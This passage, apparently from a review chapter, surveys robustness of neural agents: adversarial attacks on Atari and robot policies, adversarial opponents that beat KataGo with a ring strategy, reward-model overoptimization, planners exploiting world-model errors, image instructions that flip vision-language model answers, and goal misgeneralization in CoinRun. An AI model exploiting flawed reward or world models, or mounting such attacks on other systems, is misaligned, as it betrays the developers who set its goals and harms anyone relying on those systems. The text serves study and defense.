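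The results fit better with the view that each detector measures similarity in whatever space the network has learned than with the view that all the detectors approximate distance in one suitable space. If they all did, changing the network should not reorder them so much. The dependence on the network is at least regular, since Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a shortlist of detectors for a different type of network from the geometry of a network's features alone. The best detector on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. But they scored detectors on how well each one separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which does not establish that similar scores mean similar risks.

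A network can also be unreliable on familiar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish several sources of error, using the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign falls outside the conditions the designers planned for. The training data may contain too few examples of a rare European sign, even though it falls within those conditions. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples of it, because of how the designers trained it.

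Measuring distance to the training images could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the sign the network failed to learn, which is close to those images. The agent's rule offers some protection against that failure because it requires a nearby record of the mentor taking the proposed action. It offers none if the network encodes the sign it failed to learn next to a sign that calls for a different action.

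## Agents facing inputs chosen by optimization

Misreading a traffic sign causes harm only when a vehicle acts on the result. When a network controls an agent's actions, one flipped decision changes the inputs that follow. Errors can add up, and the agent may be unable to undo them.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle can move one crate per step for ten steps and makes an error on 5% of steps. If an error only wastes a step, the vehicle moves 9.5 crates on average. If an error sends it off the edge of a loading dock, it moves 7.6 crates on average and has a 40% chance of falling within the ten steps. Over 100 steps, the averages are 95 and 19 crates. An attacker who can flip only one decision can choose the worst moment to do it. If the vehicle makes no other errors in a ten-step run, flipping its first decision reduces the total by one crate when the error is recoverable and by all ten when it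 is not.

Many errors fall in between. A wrong turn might take the vehicle into an aisle where its network makes errors on 30% of steps. One flipped decision at the start then raises the average number of errors over the remaining nine steps from 0.45 to 2.7.

### Small changes to what a policy observes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the one-step gradient attack to networks that play four Atari video games. Each input consisted of the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels, so the input dimension d was 28,224. A game has no labels, so the attack treated the action the policy ranked highest as correct and changed the image to make that action less likely. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one brightness step, so rounding to the usual 255 steps would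 erase it. The result is strong evidence that the policies are unstable, but an attacker could make such a small change only with access to the numbers inside the system.

Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. With the same total budget, an attacker can turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. That example is weaker evidence about stability, because a person who saw only the altered image might also follow the wrong ball. In most games, changes computed for one policy also lowered the scores of policies trained with a different algorithm, though by less.

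Adversarial training can shift a policy's weakness to a different kind of input change without removing it. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) compared the smallest changes that fool ordinary and adversarially trained Atari policies. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained policies were concentrated in lower frequencies, meaning broad, gradual variations across the image.

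Current robots often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a surface pattern for a sphere and tested it in the robot's view, both in simulation and on real robots. It reduced the average success rates of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%, and in complex scenes success fell almost to zero. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) made a printed-style patch that works without knowledge of the model's design or the robot arm. The patch pushes the image's encoding away from both its usual place and the instruction's encoding. Their defense retrains the image encoder to give clean and altered images similar encodings, as the robust CLIP distances do. *When Alignment Fails*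 (2025) adds attacks on the wording of the instruction and on the match between words and image.

The sphere and the patch are visible and change some pixels a lot, so they are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. But placing an irrelevant object beside the task usually doesn't change the correct movement, just as rewording a question doesn't change its correct answer.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

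Another agent can also cause failures through its actions alone, without altering any observation. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner must reach a finish line and a blocker must stop it. Each robot observes the positions of its own joints and its opponent's. The runner had learned from at least 680 million steps of play. Gleave and colleagues kept it fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

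The new blocker lies on the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. What the runner saw must have caused the falls, because it beat the new blocker 99% of the time when the blocker's position in its input was replaced with a fixed, typical value. With this change, the runner did worse than before against the normal blocker.

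Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these losses, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner. The attack was less successful in a sumo game, where a wrestler loses by falling over. The adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring, and two of the three opponents lost to it less often than to an ordinary wrestler.

Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The extra training may therefore have removed the runner's original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

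### Defeats of superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially capable, so the next test used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, which plays far better than any person. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned by playing against itself.

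Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The adversary's first version got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule stopped this. The next version got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is clearly superhuman. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

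The adversary is a weak player that loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve, and they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They then trained new adversaries against each program. All the adversaries in this table use some form of the ring:

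| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

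More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The repairs also helped. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, and the adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. New attacks are harder to defend against than known ones, because in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

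Training on more, and more varied, attacks might close the gap. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to find, without training an opponent, situations that an agent handles badly. A different network design may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers resisted the original ring attack better than using convolutional layers alone, though a newly trained adversary would be a harder test.

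### A failure to carry a skill across

None of the Go defeats requires two nearly identical inputs with different answers. The adversary needs many moves to build the ring, and the resulting position may be far from any in KataGo's training games. The skill that fails to carry over is counting the empty points next to a group, which works the same way for a ring as for any other shape. People who can do it for other shapes can do it for a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the variants of the attack differ little in difficulty for a person, yet a program that had learned to handle some of them still lost to new ones.

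KataGo's developer gives a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Situations with rings vary greatly but rarely arise when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them, and what it learns about other groups does not transfer well enough. In *Go has been un-solved*, the developer estimates that such positions made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of training games. Adding them at about that rate soon changed the network's predictions in many cases.

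These defeats are therefore evidence against stability across situations that call for the same reasoning. They do not measure stability within a small ball around a given position. The number of changed stones would also be a poor measure of distance, much like the number of edits to a text, because one stone can decide whether a large group survives.

The Go defeats are more directly relevant to the assumption of a smooth adversary. Suppose ring positions have a baseline probability of 0.1%, but an opponent that chooses its moves to cause failures can make one almost certain at some step. Then κ is at most about 0.001, so the term 1/κ in the limit on the default policy's mistakes is at least about 1,000.

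Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploits excessive invariance. KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it will recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. According to the developer, the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule changes. The rule almost never matters in ordinary play, so the network had learned to ignore it.

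### When the agent searches for its own errors

An agent can produce optimized inputs without an opponent. Many agents consider a large number of possible actions, score each with a learned function, and take the one with the highest score. If the function has errors, this search favors actions whose scores are too high.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, but the function wrongly scores it as safe and better than everything else. An agent that picks an action at random takes a wrongly scored one with a probability of 0.01%. An agent that searches N independent candidates finds at least one with probability

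1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

Suppose each candidate action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a harmful action wrongly scored as the best. The chance that a search over N candidates finds at least one such action is about 1% for N = 100, 63% for N = 10,000, and more than 99.99% for N = 100,000. The agent takes such an action whenever it finds one, because the action looks best. Ten steps with 1,000 candidates each also give a 63% chance of at least one such action, and one may be enough if the harm is irreversible. Real candidates are not independent. Similar candidates may share the same errors, which makes the search less likely to find one, but a search that concentrates on high-scoring regions may find errors faster.

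Searching through more candidates can improve an agent's choice even when its scores contain errors. Suppose each action's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest score among 10,000 candidates then averages about 5.4, half of it true quality and half error. The agent greatly overestimates the action it chooses, but the action is still good, and adding candidates would improve the choice on average. More searching makes the choice worse only if the largest errors grow faster than the largest differences in true quality.

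### Over-optimized reward models

Experiments with language models show that this can happen. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then adjust a language model to produce responses that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges, which made the "true" reward cheap to measure. As the researchers optimized harder against the learned reward model, the "true" reward rose, then fell.

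The fall appears even when developers adjust the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits both cases:

R(D) = D(α − β log D).

Here R is the gain in true reward, and α and β are fitted constants. D is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the adjusted model's responses have moved from the original model's. The gain peaks at D = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at D = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times larger whatever the constants are.

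One reply is to limit the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the data consist of M comparisons, and each response is relevant to a share p of prompts. The gain at a divergence of K is then at most

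s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More optimization cannot raise this limit once the divergence exceeds about log(pM). Taking the best of N responses gives a divergence of roughly log N − 1, so the number of responses worth searching should grow no faster than the amount of data. More data helps slowly, since √log M rises by only about 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. In experiments that chose among up to 8,192 responses, the peak reward followed this pattern closely. Those experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, so the results may differ for human preferences.

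A fall in reward is usually recoverable because a developer can discard the model. But in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that in complex environments, under conditions they specify, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

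### Exploited world models

A world model is a network that predicts the outcomes of an agent's actions. An agent can plan by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to its goal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested what happens as this search continues. In each of 30 rounds, a standard planner tried 300 sequences of actions in the world model, kept the 30 whose predicted outcomes were closest to the goal, and sampled new sequences near those. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator.

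In a task called Wall, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcome kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems solved in at least one round. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

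Part of the result on Wall comes from faulty data. The training images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both, and the planner exploited the contradiction. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The usual measure of the model's accuracy had not revealed the fault, so a designer might not know there was anything to correct.

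On Wall, the tested scores for how familiar a predicted future looked separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as guessing. The planner had searched for a future that looked right, so all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image would be. An agent that applied its familiarity threshold to predicted situations would approve these plans.

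### Limiting the search and checking its result

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall:

| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Full search | 39% |
| Keep every action within the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five world models | 61% |
| Penalize actions that don't match the predicted movement | 76% |

The last method uses a small network to infer the total action between two successive predicted states, and penalizes a plan if its total differs. The penalty raised success for all seven planners that had lost many problems, but it did not significantly help the other six and lowered some of their results. The penalty is also a learned function that the planner searches against, and 10% of the solved problems on Wall still ended in failure.

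An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement among networks misses errors that the networks share. However, Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such penalties reduced over-optimization of reward models.

Limiting the search gives a guarantee that does not depend on recognizing errors. If an agent considers 10,000 candidates and picks at random among the 100 with the highest scores, it takes a wrongly scored action with a probability of at most 1%, instead of 63%. In effect, the limit turns the agent's search into a smooth adversary with κ = 1/100, where the baseline is a random choice of action. The limit also lowers the average true quality of the chosen action, from 2.7 to 1.9 in the bell-curve example. How much the guarantee protects depends on how safe the baseline is. If one random action in 50 is disastrous, a guarantee that the agent is at most 100 times as likely to take one gives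 no protection.

Replanning lets an agent correct a bad plan after seeing its first results. On the Wall task, with each search limited to ten rounds, the standard planner solved 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% when allowed a second. Adding the penalty for mismatched actions raised these rates to 66% and 89%. The penalty therefore made little difference when the agent could try again, but it would have raised success by 12 percentage points if a failed first plan had been irreversible.

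## Agents facing ordinary variation without an attacker

Most agents have no attacker, and many don't search hard enough to find inputs that fool their own networks. They still encounter fog, dirty lenses and moved furniture. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples matter for such agents.

One argument is that adversarial examples hardly matter without an attacker, because natural changes aren't chosen to cause errors. The results on noise show that a random change usually has to be many times larger than an adversarial one to flip a decision, so an agent could run for years without encountering an adversarial example.

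The opposing argument is that adversarial examples are a symptom of networks relying on patterns that people ignore, and that ordinary variation can disturb those patterns too. Natural changes also differ from random noise. Moving a black square by one pixel, as in the earlier example, changes the image by 24.5 in L2 distance, about ten times as much as the changes that made AlexNet classify images as ostriches.

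If the first argument is right, a network that fails under every attack should still make very few errors under mild natural changes. If the second is right, the network should often fail under those changes too, and training that protects against either attacks or natural changes should also protect against the other.

### Corrupted and unusual photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of natural corruption. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog, low contrast and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. To score a network, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates over the five levels of each kind and divided by AlexNet's total. They then averaged the results over all 15 kinds and expressed the average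 as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a common classifier at the time, scored 76.7, meaning it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted photographs. Most of this improvement came from its higher general accuracy. It made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs.

Networks have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for a network trained on unlabeled images, with a simple classifier added on top. This network made about 27% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs and about 20% as many on corrupted ones, so its advantage was larger on corrupted images. However, the test may also have become easier. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, cites an argument that ImageNet-C is now often familiar to networks trained on huge collections of web images.

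Other tests use photographs that nobody has altered. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that show ordinary ImageNet classes but that many classifiers mislabel. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how ImageNet-A was built. A ResNet-50 labeled photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, and the researchers discarded those it labeled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. Further filtering left 7,500. Because the photographs were selected for causing errors, ImageNet-A does not measure how often such errors occur.

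ImageNet-V2 is a better guide to frequency, because it is an alternative set of test photographs for the same classes and nobody chose them for their difficulty. According to the survey, accuracy on it was roughly 11 to 14% lower than on the original test for many kinds of network. ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds, rotated and from different viewpoints. The table gives the accuracy of two of the best networks in the DINOv3 comparison:

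| Photographs | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| ObjectNet | 79.0% | 80.2% |

Both networks correctly classify most of the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the earlier networks' weaknesses explain many of those failures. Their accuracy still drops by seven or eight percentage points on ImageNet-V2.

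A mistake on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet is weak evidence about local generalization of decisions, since there may be no nearby photograph that the network labels correctly. Moving a single image slightly is a more direct test.

### Small shifts

Early networks did badly on tests of ordinary variation. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel shift, not searched for, fooled networks 30% of the time. This figure may be too high for ordinary photographs, because the procedure included shrinking each image and placing it inside a larger one, which the networks had not seen in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the one before. When the image gradually changed size, a ResNet-18 classifier changed its label between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time.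 At that rate, the label for the same object would change almost five times over 30 steps.

Vision-language models also change their answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked several models questions about images, then moved each image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels in either direction. In one example, a model said that an image contained two monarch butterflies, then said that it did not after a shift of two pixels. The model was not close to undecided in that example, because the probabilities of its answers changed a great deal. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on a newer model with a different set of questions:

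| Model | Answers changed by a shift | Images affected by at least one shift |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (Wani and colleagues) | 6% | 17% |

These failures cluster in certain images. If each of the eight shifts independently changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, about 49% of images would be affected by at least one shift, but only 19% were. Most images are therefore stable under all eight shifts, while a minority are very unstable.

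Both studies also report higher totals, but these include tests in which the researchers wrote instructions on some images for what the model should answer, which is not ordinary variation. These instructions affected 92% of images for GPT-4o and account for nearly all of its overall figure of 93%. The shifts are also slightly artificial, because pixels pushed off one side of the image reappear on the other.

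The models in the table are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may be more stable. But in Wani and colleagues' tests, larger models were more accurate and at least as sensitive to small changes as smaller ones.

Average accuracy would hide most of this instability. In Wani and colleagues' tests, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. If an agent makes one of these new errors and it can't be undone, the gains do little to offset it.

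But an agent can use the instability as a warning. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model was far more likely to be right about an image if its answer stayed the same under all the changes. An agent could shift its camera image by a few pixels in several directions and ask for help if the proposed action changes. This check misses errors that persist across the shifts, but it needs no attacker, mentor or measure of familiarity.

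Small shifts can also disturb the encoding that an agent might use to judge familiarity. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, which brings new scenery in at the edge of the image. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the encoding of about 40% of test images in leading networks, including a version of CLIP. Networks designed to withstand shifts in which pixels reappear on the other side still failed 11% of the time when the shifts were more realistic. Shifman and Weiss's own method reduced the failure rate of leading networks to less than 5% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

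In these tests, a given shift of a few pixels changed between 4% and 8% of answers, so the first argument is wrong if it means that ordinary changes hardly ever flip a decision. It is right that an attack is far worse, since an attacker can fool an ordinary network on almost every image.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

The second argument also predicts that protecting a network against attacks will protect it against natural changes. The evidence here is mixed.

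Several results support the prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defense that attackers had already learned to bypass, still made a network's labels about 41% less likely to change between neighboring frames. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It also helped on four of the five sets of medical images described earlier. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares 6,466 network designs and finds that those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to be more accurate under every kind of corruption except changes in contrast.

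Other results show that adversarial training can make networks less robust to ordinary variation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training against L-infinity changes can make ImageNet classifiers much worse under corruption, especially fog and low contrast. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks did worse when the contrast changed. The adversarially trained CLIP model described earlier also did much worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-A. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their experiments that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

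Part of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The study of 6,466 designs recommends choosing among adversarially trained networks, and its correlation compares those designs with one another. The ImageNet experiments test whether adversarial training improves on ordinary training. The correlation could hold among adversarially trained networks even if, as a group, they do worse in fog than ordinary networks.

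The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of corruption. The training prepares a network for changes that are small in every pixel, and sensor noise resembles these more than fog does. Halving an image's contrast around middle gray moves a white pixel from 1 to 0.75. This change of 0.25 is about 16 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, far outside the range that the training covers. The training may even shift a network's weaknesses toward broad changes of this kind, as it did for the Atari policies described earlier.

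Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat stability under attack as a stand-in for stability under only some corruptions. For other corruptions, they argue, researchers need attacks that search through the same kind of change, for example to find the worst rotation. Where researchers cannot describe the natural changes mathematically, they have no worst-case test. The size of the changes used in training also matters, since *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies counterexamples to earlier conclusions when those changes are smaller.

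*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that robustness to artificial corruptions does not bring robustness to real differences between sets of photographs, and that training on one kind of corruption does not transfer well to others. Laugros and colleagues, however, found that training on a carefully chosen set of corruptions did help with new ones. In either case, designers still have to test a vehicle in fog to know how it will behave there.

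### From images to actions

Agents face ordinary variation from many sources. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that loosen and vibrate, heavier rain than the designers expected, and software that reads a temperature in the wrong unit. Some conditions are missing from the training data because they are too dangerous or expensive to record.

Many of these changes persist. A smudged lens affects every image until someone cleans it, so an agent can make the same error hundreds of times in a row. The chance of failure on a single random image does not measure this repetition.

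*LatentUM* (2026) illustrates how a change in appearance can affect a plan. A vision-language model learned to plan routes through small mazes while avoiding holes. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on five kinds of change: new artwork for the objects, altered colors and image quality, grayscale images, a larger maze, and harmless objects that looked like holes or the goal.

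The model completed fewer mazes under every change, although it still chose the best step most of the time. Some drop is expected in any task with many steps, but much of this one occurred because the model often moved correctly to the goal and then failed to detect that it had arrived. Its planning carried over to the new images, but its test for when to stop depended on what the goal looked like.

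Failures outside the laboratory often involve more than a tiny change to a familiar input, as in two cases Plaut cites. The first is a 2018 collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that one cause was the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing the street away from a crosswalk. The second is a study in which networks trained to find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on those from other hospitals.

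A change in wording can affect an agent that works from text the way a change in lighting affects one that works from images, as described earlier. An agent that reads many reports a day will encounter many wordings.

### The moved coin

An agent can also remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the video game described earlier. The agent ran past the coin that had moved, but it still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way to the end of the level.

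Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards didn't distinguish the two goals. The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find yellow lines in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

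The CoinRun agent's failure is not one of local generalization of decisions, because its decision is, if anything, too stable. Adding a coin to the middle of a level changes only a few pixels but also changes the correct action, whereas an adversarial example changes the network's decision and leaves the correct action the same. A certificate that the agent's action stays the same when a few pixels change would prove that it ignores the coin.

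The failure occurs far from the training data, because the test levels differ from all the training levels in the one respect that separates the two goals. This difference changes pixel distance very little, but under a distance measure suited to the task, a level with a coin in the middle would be far from the training levels.

The remedy also differs from those for adversarial examples. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But in a maze where the goal had always been in one corner, the agent kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the goal over quite a large area. The designer also has to know which feature to vary, and it is hard to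 think of everything that happened to stay constant in training.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent that could recognize the moved coin as unfamiliar would not need such training, because it could ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The mentor was a second agent trained with coins in random places. At each step, the first agent either acted or let the mentor choose the action. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask, and kept the rate of asking equal because any method looks good if it asks all the time.

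Five methods had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure which action to take, for example when no action had a high probability. All five did better than never asking, but worse than asking at random steps. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found nothing there, and seldom when it passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns what familiar data look like and scores how unusual a new input is. It was barely better than the first five methods when given the raw images. Given the agent's internal values instead, it did about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

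To find out what was missing, they trained two more policies to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels themselves. A real agent could not do this, but it shows how much better a method could do. Both policies greatly outperformed all the others. The first received the images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the original agent's internal values and asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

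Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal values do not represent the coin. If so, a scene has the same encoding with or without the coin, even though the two cases require different actions, so no threshold on distances between those values could make the agent react to the coin. This is the dangerous kind of encoding error described earlier, and here it arose from ordinary training, without an attacker.

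The CoinRun results that Plaut describes, mentioned earlier, come from a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In the follow-up, asking the mentor for help when no action had a high probability was one of the two best methods, unlike in the original experiment. After one request, the mentor now controlled the agent for the rest of the level. This made a request at the far wall more useful, because the mentor could go back for the coin.

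The meaning of "random" had also changed. In the follow-up, the random method decided at the start of a level whether to hand over control. The method Trinh and colleagues had called random, which asks for help with a fixed probability at every step, was now listed separately and shared first place. If that probability is 1%, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. An agent that has run past the coin spends longer on the level, so it is more likely to get help.

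In both studies, sophisticated detectors did not recognize the moved coin. Plaut adds that the timer works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, a request made after it got there would be too late.

### How many failures are catastrophic

Even a very reliable agent will fail if it makes enough decisions. An agent that fails on average once in a million decisions can be expected to fail ten times in ten million. A warehouse vehicle that makes ten decisions per second makes ten million in less than 12 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles makes that many in about 17 minutes.

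How much this matters depends on the share of failures that do irreparable harm, here written q. The expected number of catastrophes is 10q. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−10q).

| Share of failures that are catastrophic | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% |

If failures come in bursts, as with a smudged lens, the expected number is the same but the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower, because the ten failures might all belong to a single incident.

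The studies above do not give a value for q. ImageNet-C counts confusing two dog breeds and missing a pedestrian as equal errors. CoinRun gives the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. An accident report describes one serious failure in detail but does not give the number of harmless failures per accident.

Plaut describes one experiment that does grade harm. Language-model agents carried out 144 tasks using tools such as web browsers, and another language model rated the safety of each run from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they must quit if they could not rule out negative consequences raised the average rating by 0.40 across 12 models and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. However, the experiment did not test whether a general reminder about safety would have had the same effect, so the improvement may not be due to the option to quit. We also cannot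 calculate q from the averages, since a few disasters and many slight lapses can produce the same average.

Measuring q, the probability that a failure is catastrophic, directly requires observing many failures. If an agent has failed ten times without a catastrophe, q could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that q is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row without a catastrophe, or 300 million decisions at one failure per million. The result would apply only to the test conditions.

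The guarantee for the agent that asks for help sets an upper limit on the added risk of each mistake rather than estimating it. But this limit would not protect an agent that measured familiarity by the CoinRun network's internal values. If two situations differ only in something the encoding leaves out, the measured distance between them is zero, however much risk that difference adds.
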